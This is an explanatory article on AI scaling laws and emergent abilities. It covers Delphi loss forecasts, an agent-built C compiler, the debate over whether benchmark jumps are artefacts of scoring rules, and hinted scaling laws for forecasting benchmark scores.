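# Gradual growth and thresholds in AI scaling: when "the same but better" is an adequate description

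## What does it mean to say that a new AI system is "the same but better"?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually build a new system by refining the methods they used for the last one and adding more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The new system usually beats its predecessor on most measures, and "the same but better" is often an adequate description of it. Sometimes it isn't, and people who planned for a slightly improved version of the old system find that their plans don't suit the new one. Both outcomes can come from the same steady growth, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

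Delphi, a family of language models from the Marin team, is an ordinary case of "the same but better". The team trained the models by one recipe, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ computing operations (FLOPs), and recorded a forecast of the largest model's final error in predicting text. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the notes to one of the smaller models, the forecast needed 300 times less computing power than the largest model's training run and came within 0.2% of the result. The largest model makes somewhat smaller errors than the others, and a formula derived from the smaller models gives the size of the improvement.

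The compiler that Nicholas Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is a different case. Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had asked successive models in the company's Claude 4 series to write a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine instructions) from scratch, good enough to build the core of the Linux operating system. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project. In February 2026, a team of 16 Opus 4.6 agents, running for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000, wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a bootable Linux for three types of processor.

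That compiler relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one start-up phase of Linux, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Despite the compiler's limits, the job that earlier models had left unfinished was done for most purposes.

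### Loss and scaling laws

*Capability* means what an AI system can do with proper prompting and equipment and enough computing time. In the compiler case, all 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel until Carlini improved their equipment by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Carlini does not report giving Opus 4.5 the same help, so the gap between the two models may be narrower than their results suggest.

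*Scale* is the size of a training effort, which researchers measure in parameters, training data or FLOPs. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *Pretraining loss* is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. After reading a passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The error is 0.69 nats if that probability was 50% and 4.61 nats if it was 1%. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demonstration, colors each token by its error and reaches its brightest red at 4.61 nats.

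A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates scale to a measured result, most often this loss. Its usual form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for model size, data or compute alike, is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + E

Here C is the scale, a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from past runs, and E is a floor that the loss can't go below because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict with certainty which name a novelist will pick for the next character. Only the part of the loss above E shrinks as C grows. If one plots that part against C with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a nearly straight line with slope −b.

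Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7 nats, b is 0.1, and a is 1 when C counts compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss above the floor by about a fifth. The right-hand column below shows the predictions of a plain power law, with no floor, drawn through the first two points.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with the floor (nats) | Forecast without the floor (nats) |
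|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10²¹ | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 10²² | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| 10²³ | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.95 | 1.68 |

Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²³, lowers the loss by half a nat. This means the probability the model gives the right token rises from about 7% to about 11%, on a geometric average. Scaling gains are small and regular in this sense. The last row also shows the careless forecast falling below 1.7, lower than any model could reach.

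*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this mistake in its own results. The plain power law forecasts too low a loss, and the error grows as the forecast extends further. Even with a floor, a forecast depends on uncertain estimates of a, b and E. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the margin of error widens as the target moves away from the pilot runs, and notes that a change in the training data or the optimization method can shift the whole curve.

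We therefore have to judge the formulas by how well they predict, and their record is mixed. Scaling laws can work well outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law for particle-physics models predicted the loss of five later models to within 0.66%, at up to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes an earlier survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. A scaling law holds for one recipe over one range, and it is credible when it predicts runs that were not used to fit it.

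### When a quantitative description is adequate

A *quantitative description* only places the new system further along the same axis as the old one. A *qualitative description* needs a new category, mechanism or rule of action to describe what the new system does. As a working definition, a quantitative description is adequate when the same variables describe the new system, the same formula predicts it, and the same decisions follow.

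OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came close to meeting all of this for ordinary users. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who tried the model before its release and put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred it to the older GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the type of question. But the price, at 30 times GPT-4o's for each unit of input, might have changed a customer's decision.

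The three conditions can fail separately, and GPT-5 illustrates this for the condition about variables. Until GPT-4.5, OpenAI had trained every new GPT model with more compute than the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI focused on post-training, the further training that comes after text prediction, on a smaller model. Explaining why GPT-5 was better therefore required a second variable besides total training compute, though someone who only wanted a better chatbot could still treat it as the next in the series.

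A forecast can also fail because it uses the right variables in the wrong formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted scaling laws to the smaller members of Pythia, an open family of language models, and extrapolated to the three largest. Without a floor, or minimum value for the loss, the formula predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from about 22% to about 6%. The original forecast missed because of its formula, not because something new had begun in the larger models. So a missed forecast is weak evidence of a qualitative change until someone has tried a better formula with the same variables.

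The compiler is a case in which decisions changed, even though all the Claude models can be placed on a single axis, such as the size of the largest project their compilers can build, with Opus 4.6 further along it. Nobody had fitted a formula to that axis, so this case doesn't test the second condition. Earlier coding tools, as Carlini points out, were designed for a user who sets a task, waits seconds or minutes, and then responds. With a team of agents that works for two weeks, the human effort goes into writing tests good enough to keep the agents on course, and there is a new worry that programmers will release software they never checked themselves. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, explains that small gains can matter this much because a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

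Whether "the same but better" is an adequate description also depends on what one wants to know. The Marin team closely forecast the loss of the Delphi models, but *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, stay at the level of noise until about 10²² FLOPs, while the 10²³ model gets 25.9% right. The description is adequate for an engineer who cares about that model's loss. It is less adequate for a teacher who wants math problems solved, because the loss formula alone does not predict the scale at which scores will rise above noise. The paper adds that lower loss does not reliably bring better task performance.

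### Sharp changes and changes in kind

Whether a change is sharp and whether it is a change in kind are separate questions, though people often confuse them. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022), an essay by a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, uses *emergence* for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, and *phase transition* only for cases where the change is sharp. Uranium changes sharply, since a little of it does nothing special but a large amount, packed densely enough, sets off a nuclear reaction. Specialization of labor developed gradually. In small populations nearly everybody had to farm or hunt, and as communities grew larger and denser, more people could do something else. A town with a locksmith is a different sort of place from a village of farmers, even though no particular birth turned one into the other.

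The reverse can also happen. If a developer in the invented example above jumps straight from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOPs, the new model will have a much lower loss, and users will see a leap. But the model still lies on the old curve, and the change looks like a leap because the developer skipped the sizes in between.

Steinhardt thought that AI had already been through several changes in kind. One came from cheaper storage. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990 (in 2021 dollars), and cheaper hardware made it practical to do machine translation by learning from examples, an idea from 1949. He listed four such changes, which he dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that breaks with past trends were becoming more frequent. He also acknowledged that selection and recency might have shaped the list. Four episodes are too few to establish a rate, but they support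 the weaker claim that such changes happen.

The idea came from a physics paper. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) argued against the view that anyone who knows the fundamental laws can work out everything built on them. Its best example is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen slips through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so over any longer period the molecule points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, heavier still, should eventually flip, but no one had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and chemists have to treat its left-handed and right-handed forms as different substances. The laws are the same for all these molecules and the flipping slows gradually, but at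 some point the chemist needs a new variable, handedness.

Anderson argues that transitions are strictly sharp only in the mathematical limit of an infinitely large system. Real systems approach that limit without reaching it, so the sharpness of their transitions is a matter of degree. He also allows that there may be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and truly complex biological or cultural ones. The essay therefore shows that a change in kind needs neither new laws nor a sudden break, but it is not evidence that neural networks undergo such a change.

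*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes that a system shows emergence when it can be described more briefly in new variables that still predict its behavior without the microscopic detail. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by pressure and flow without tracking single molecules. The change need not be abrupt. By this standard, a jump in a benchmark score is weak evidence of emergence, and researchers have to show that the network has formed new internal representations that account for its behavior. In AI, however, the term has come to imply suddenness. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made the term popular, leaves suddenness out of its formal definition, as CSET notes, though the abilities it describes are clearly meant to be sudden.

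Anderson ended with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and with an exchange from Paris in the 1920s. Fitzgerald said that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway answered that they have more money. Hemingway's quantitative description would be adequate for assessing taxes, but probably not for writing a novel about the rich.

### Five kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" covers at least five things in discussions of AI.

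- A *measurement threshold* is a jump that the scoring rule produces while the underlying performance changes smoothly.
- A *mechanism threshold* is a point at which a model starts to solve a task by a different internal process.
- A *use threshold* is a level at which a gradual gain changes what people can or must do.
- A *feedback threshold* is a level above which growth sustains or accelerates itself.
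- A *stipulated threshold* is a line that somebody draws by decision on a gradual scale, such as a legal limit or a company's safety level.

These thresholds affect the working definition in different ways. A measurement threshold makes the formula fail for one score, though a finer score may restore the smooth curve. A mechanism threshold requires new variables, at least for anyone studying the inside of the network, but it may not visibly change the average loss. The compiler crossed a use threshold. With feedback, the law that links loss to compute can still hold while forecasts of next year's compute fail, because the systems now help to produce that compute. A stipulated threshold changes decisions by rule, even when the systems just above and just below it are nearly identical.

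## Do benchmark scores jump as models grow, or does the scoring make them look as if they do?

The usual evidence that a model has gained a new ability is a jump in a benchmark score, like the one the Delphi models made on grade-school math. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps happen in the models or are measurement thresholds produced by the scoring rule. The answer differs from task to task.

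### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance as scale increases, then rises well above chance past some critical point.

The paper drew on published results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each prompt contained one or more solved examples followed by a new question, and the models were given no further training. The table covers three of the tasks. The arithmetic test is part of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and has three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.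 Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Next model, well above chance | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 2 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
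| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

A score that stays flat as models grow can be misleading, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design, later succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

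The last column of the table is a reason for caution. On MMLU, Gopher and Chinchilla had no models between the one that scored at chance and the one that scored clearly above it. Scores could have climbed gradually over a fortyfold increase in compute, and the graph would look the same. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is harder to dismiss this way because compute only doubled there.

Wei and colleagues recognized that these scales can differ between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near it despite having more parameters and using more compute. Better training data is one possible reason. They also raised the main objection to their own evidence, which is that giving credit only for a perfect answer can make many small improvements look like a sudden jump. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss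 was already improving among small LaMDA models whose scores were still close to chance.

### How a scoring rule can turn smooth progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built this objection into a full explanation. They start from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the average error per token, in nats, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

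error(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−error), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the right answer is L tokens long (L counts tokens here and does not stand for the loss), and the scoring rule, *exact match*, gives a point only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of each other,

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

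A more lenient rule counts the wrong tokens, which number about L × (1 − p) on average. This count falls linearly as p rises, while p^L stays close to zero over most of the range and then rises steeply. The table shows this for a 20-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Error per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
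| 0.70 | 0.36 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between the first row and the third, the model eliminates most of its mistakes, but its exact-match score barely rises. At p = 0.70, the model would usually score zero on a 100-question test. When p then rises from 0.90 to 0.99, accuracy rises from 12% to 82%.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, since one wrong digit often leads to another, but the formula's curves still look much like the published ones. The formula produces a steep climb rather than a break, and the climb from 12% to 82% requires a tenfold cut in the error rate, which may take a great deal of compute. The climb is more likely to look like a jump if the test is too short to register very low scores and if few large models are available. Schaeffer and colleagues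 include both factors in their explanation, alongside the harsh scoring rule.

Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different argument, because the answer is a single letter. A model earns a point only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as a pass mark on a hidden continuous score. If the hidden score grows as a·log(s) + b with scale s, the model fails the question until it is large enough for the score to reach the mark, and passes at every larger scale.

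### The evidence for the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

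They also generated more test questions to measure very low scores properly, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected from p^L. Since only the scoring changed and the outputs stayed the same, this is good evidence that exact match caused the arithmetic jump. It is weaker evidence that the underlying progress is smooth, because the sample has no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and almost any four points that rise steadily will look smooth.

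The team then surveyed BIG-bench. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had hand-labeled a list of emergent abilities, and only four of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics produced any of them. Two of the four, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the listed abilities. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jump vanished when the researchers used a continuous score based on the probabilities of all the options.

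Finally, they created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt change. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs make steadily smaller errors as they grow. When the researchers instead scored the same networks by the share of photographs whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, an "ability to reconstruct images" suddenly appeared. Networks that recognize handwritten characters gave a similar result when they got credit only for classifying every image in a series correctly.

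The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can by itself create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still display emergent abilities, even if the ones reported so far are probably a mirage. They add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families to choose from, a few curves are likely to look abrupt by chance.

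### Jumps that survive finer scoring

The 2022 paper contained some evidence against this explanation. Wei and colleagues had rescored three BIG-bench tasks with every metric the collection provides, including several that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this with simulations in which ROUGE-L-Sum, a common partial-credit metric, drops sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still exaggerate small differences.

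Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained over 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the team tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The team gave all the models the same 12 tests and plotted their scores against pretraining loss instead of size or compute.

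Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The 28 smaller runs all stayed near chance on these four.

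Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With η for the threshold, the score above chance is

0 if the loss is η or more, and f(loss) if the loss is below η

where f rises as the loss falls. This fits easily with a smooth scaling law. If the loss follows a·C^(−b) + E, it reaches η when the compute is

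C* = (a / (η − E))^(1/b)

With the invented numbers from the previous section (a = 1, b = 0.1, E = 1.7, and C in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs), a model reaches a loss threshold of 2.2 at about 10²³ FLOPs and a threshold of 2.1 at about 10²⁴. The loss falls smoothly, but the score doesn't move until the model has had enough compute to reach the threshold, and a small change in the threshold changes the compute needed tenfold.

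To address the scoring objection, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability the model assigned to the right option, stayed flat until loss fell below the same threshold as for accuracy, and then rose. The second, the *Brier score*, sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before loss reached that threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

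Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that puts all its confidence in option A, whatever the question, gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% halves that score to 0.75, although it ignores the question too. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model has learned something about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth Brier curves in the 2023 paper have the same problem, and that only the largest LaMDA model had done better than giving every option 25%. This depends on a guess about how the other team normalized its numbers, so it is less certain than what Du and colleagues found in their own experiment.

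The experiment shows a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since scores rise gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The continuous measures cover only the two exam benchmarks, so p^L could still explain the flat stretch on the math problems, where the whole answer has to match. The 2.2 figure also depends on the text and tokens this team used, so another developer's models could start to improve at a different loss.

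Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the scoring explanation. The probability of the right answer among everything the model might write improves most smoothly. On a multiple-choice test, that probability can rise while the probabilities of the wrong options rise just as fast, because the model is only learning what an answer looks like. Wei and colleagues had seen this in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss fell for right and wrong options together, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose sharply.

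Schaeffer himself came to a similar view of multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed five model families through 12 benchmarks, one question at a time. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score changed little, but converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation further.

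They give an example in which a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right option out of four. The model answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets more than 0.4. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them has a probability close to or above the right one's. So using a continuous score is not enough to make a multiple-choice benchmark predictable. The next section covers whether anything else would.

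### When only a complete answer is useful

Suppose the correct sum is 8,237 and each digit is a token. The answers 8,238 and 3,237 are both one edit away, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000, and either would be wrong for somebody making a payment. A model that can't add can also earn partial credit by learning that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits and guessing a plausible first digit. Edit distance can therefore reward a model for something other than the ability to add, much as the Brier score rewards a model when it stops being overconfident.

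Exact match is often closer to what people want. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's compiler passed test suites but failed on real large projects. A test suite gives partial credit because each small program counts separately. A large project is more like a 20-token answer scored by exact match, since one unsupported feature can stop the whole build. Test-suite results alone would have shown good progress even though the compiler was no closer to a successful Linux build.

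How easy it is to check an answer also matters. If a user can easily recognize a correct answer and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average, which may be acceptable. A model that succeeds 0.08% of the time needs about 1,250. If nobody can check the answer, even an 82% success rate may be too low.

A jump in exact match can therefore be both a measurement threshold and a use threshold. A customer may correctly infer from it that the product has become useful, while a researcher may draw the wrong conclusion about how the model changed. Partial credit works better for the researcher, as long as it rewards steps towards the ability rather than how the answer looks.

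### Mixing easy and hard questions

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and it can follow a different trend from the scores on groups of those questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and rose again. Below a certain scale, the two trends roughly canceled out, so the average stayed flat. Above it, both groups improved and the average rose sharply.

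A small example with invented scores shows the effect.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 14% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 (largest) | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

Somebody who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing happened until the fourth model. In fact the models were changing all along.

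A model can do worse on hard questions than an even smaller one that guesses if it has learned some of the subject but overlooks a detail such as a negation. One of Wu and Lo's examples asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave only 18% to the right option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest, more speculatively, that the dip on easy questions comes from a form of overfitting that larger models outgrow. They also sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them, so small models were bound to score low on the hard group. This doesn't by itself explain why the scores fell before they rose.

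The study's 56 models also fill in much of the gap in model size that Gopher and Chinchilla left in the 2022 evidence, and MMLU scores still turn upwards fairly sharply, at around 3 × 10²² FLOPs. Scores on both MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic also turn upwards this way under a continuous score. On a Persian question-answering task, however, the continuous score rises smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The models come from many developers, who used different data and methods, and Wu and Lo picked out the turning points by eye. They studied six multiple-choice tasks and do not claim that every jump has this cause.

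Averaging over questions of varied difficulty can also hide jumps. For example, a model might pass each question once its hidden score on that question exceeds a pass mark, and its average hidden score might rise by one point with each tenfold increase in compute. Consider the tenfold increase that takes the average from half a point below the mark to half a point above it. If the questions are about equally hard, with hidden scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, accuracy rises from about 1% to 99%. If the questions vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 3, accuracy rises only from 43% to 57%. Each question still flips from fail to pass at some scale, but those scales differ so much that the average hardly shows the flips. A pass mark therefore produces a jump in the overall score only when many questions reach it at about the same scale.

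### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Reviews from 2026 accept that scoring can create jumps but differ on how much it explains. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that nonlinear metrics such as accuracy largely explain why the jumps look sharp. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still counts emergent abilities among the most interesting phenomena in the field, but describes their suddenness as contested.

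In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. Their evidence includes the experiments by Du and colleagues and by Wu and Lo, along with sharp changes that other researchers have found inside networks during training. The same Wu helped lead the survey and worked on the difficulty study, so the two are not fully independent.

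According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives a change of metric, of prompt and of the subset of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic does not survive a change of metric. The jump on MMLU does, in two separate studies, but sorting the questions by difficulty shows that performance within the groups changes even where the overall curve is flat. Finding a mechanism is the hardest requirement, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

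## Can a jump be predicted from models that still score zero?

It is hard to establish what caused a jump inside a model. A more practical question is whether results from smaller models could have predicted it. Under the working definition, a quantitative description requires the same formula to predict the new system. A formula fitted to small models meets this condition if it predicts the scale at which scores will rise sharply and how high they will go, however steep the jump looks. Similarly, a solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, but astronomers can explain it with their existing theory of orbits.

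The 2022 definition of an emergent ability also depends on whether the ability can be predicted, so an ability can stop being emergent once somebody finds a better way to forecast it, even if the models don't change.

### Why a row of near-zero scores gives no forecast

Forecasters often describe benchmark accuracy with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs, and levels off near 100%. If c is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute,

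accuracy = σ(β₁·c + β₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

β₁ sets how steep the climb is, and the two numbers together set where it happens. If every available model sits on the flat left end of the curve, the estimates of both steepness and location depend on tiny differences between the models' scores. As an invented example, suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs answers one of 200 test questions correctly. The table shows how the forecast for a 10²³ FLOP model depends on the score of a 10²⁰ FLOP model.

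| Correct answers by the 10²⁰ model | Its score | Forecast for the 10²³ model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 58% |

When models score near zero, one lucky answer can change a forecast from failure to moderate success. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that a model would score 2.6% on GSM8K's test set by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

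van Adrichem and colleagues give a real example from Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest models' scores on AIME, a competition math exam for high-school students. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

One approach is to predict accuracy from the loss, which keeps improving while accuracy is stuck. One formula predicts the loss on worked solutions from compute, and a second converts that loss into accuracy. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the smaller Delphi models, it predicted almost zero accuracy for the larger ones, because they had fitted the second formula to the smaller models' near-zero scores. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second formula, but small errors in the predicted loss then produced large errors in the predicted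 accuracy. A developer training the world's most capable model couldn't use this fix, because there would be no stronger models to add.

### Giving small models part of the answer

*Hinted Scaling Laws* makes the benchmark easier by a controlled amount, so that even weak models get some questions right. The researchers start with a correct worked solution to each problem and remove the final answer so that a model can't copy it. A number H, the hint level, sets how much help the model gets, and they tried three kinds of help.

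- *Truncation* puts the first part of the solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- *Masking* shows the solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words are visible.
- *Logit mixing* brings in a stronger "teacher" model. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by H, add them to the small model's, and draw the next token from the combined scores.

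At H = 0, all three give the original benchmark. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without help, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. On GSM8K, the Delphi models had needed about 10²² FLOPs to rise above noise. When they could see half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%.

The researchers then fitted a single formula to all the models and hint levels together:

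accuracy(c, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·c + β₂·H + β₃))

The S-curve now runs from a lower end B to a ceiling A, which can be below 100%. F is the floor, the score a model gets when it can't really do the task. The predicted score stays at F until the S-curve rises above it, then follows the curve. A formula with no jump can therefore describe a long flat stretch followed by a climb.

The formula adds compute and help together, so one can substitute for the other at a fixed rate. One unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, 1.5 units of help would have the same effect as three tenfold increases, so a 10²⁰ FLOP model with that much help would score the same as a 10²³ FLOP model with none. Small models with plenty of help therefore show how scores rise, and setting H to 0 gives the forecast for a large model working alone. The forecast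 is only as good as the assumption that the rate stays the same. The data fit this assumption closely for logit mixing on Delphi, but somewhat less well for masking among the smallest models.

Not every kind of help works. Suppose the researchers simply handed a model the right answer with probability H. Its accuracy would be

H + (1 − H) × (accuracy without help)

Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that if the effect of any kind of help depends only on a model's unaided score, all models that score zero alone will have identical results at every hint level, so testing them with hints adds no information. Partial solutions are informative because models with the same score of zero already differ in how well they can continue from a good start, a difference the unaided score doesn't reflect.

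### How well the hinted forecasts did

The main test used Delphi, which has models at twelve compute budgets. The teacher for logit mixing was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the full solution and asked to solve the problem another way. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, and it predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. The prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to a hundred times more compute (10²² FLOPs).

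The result held across nine different cutoffs for which models to include. The logit-mixing forecast was off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most. But these figures rely on averaging several training runs for most budgets. With only one run per budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

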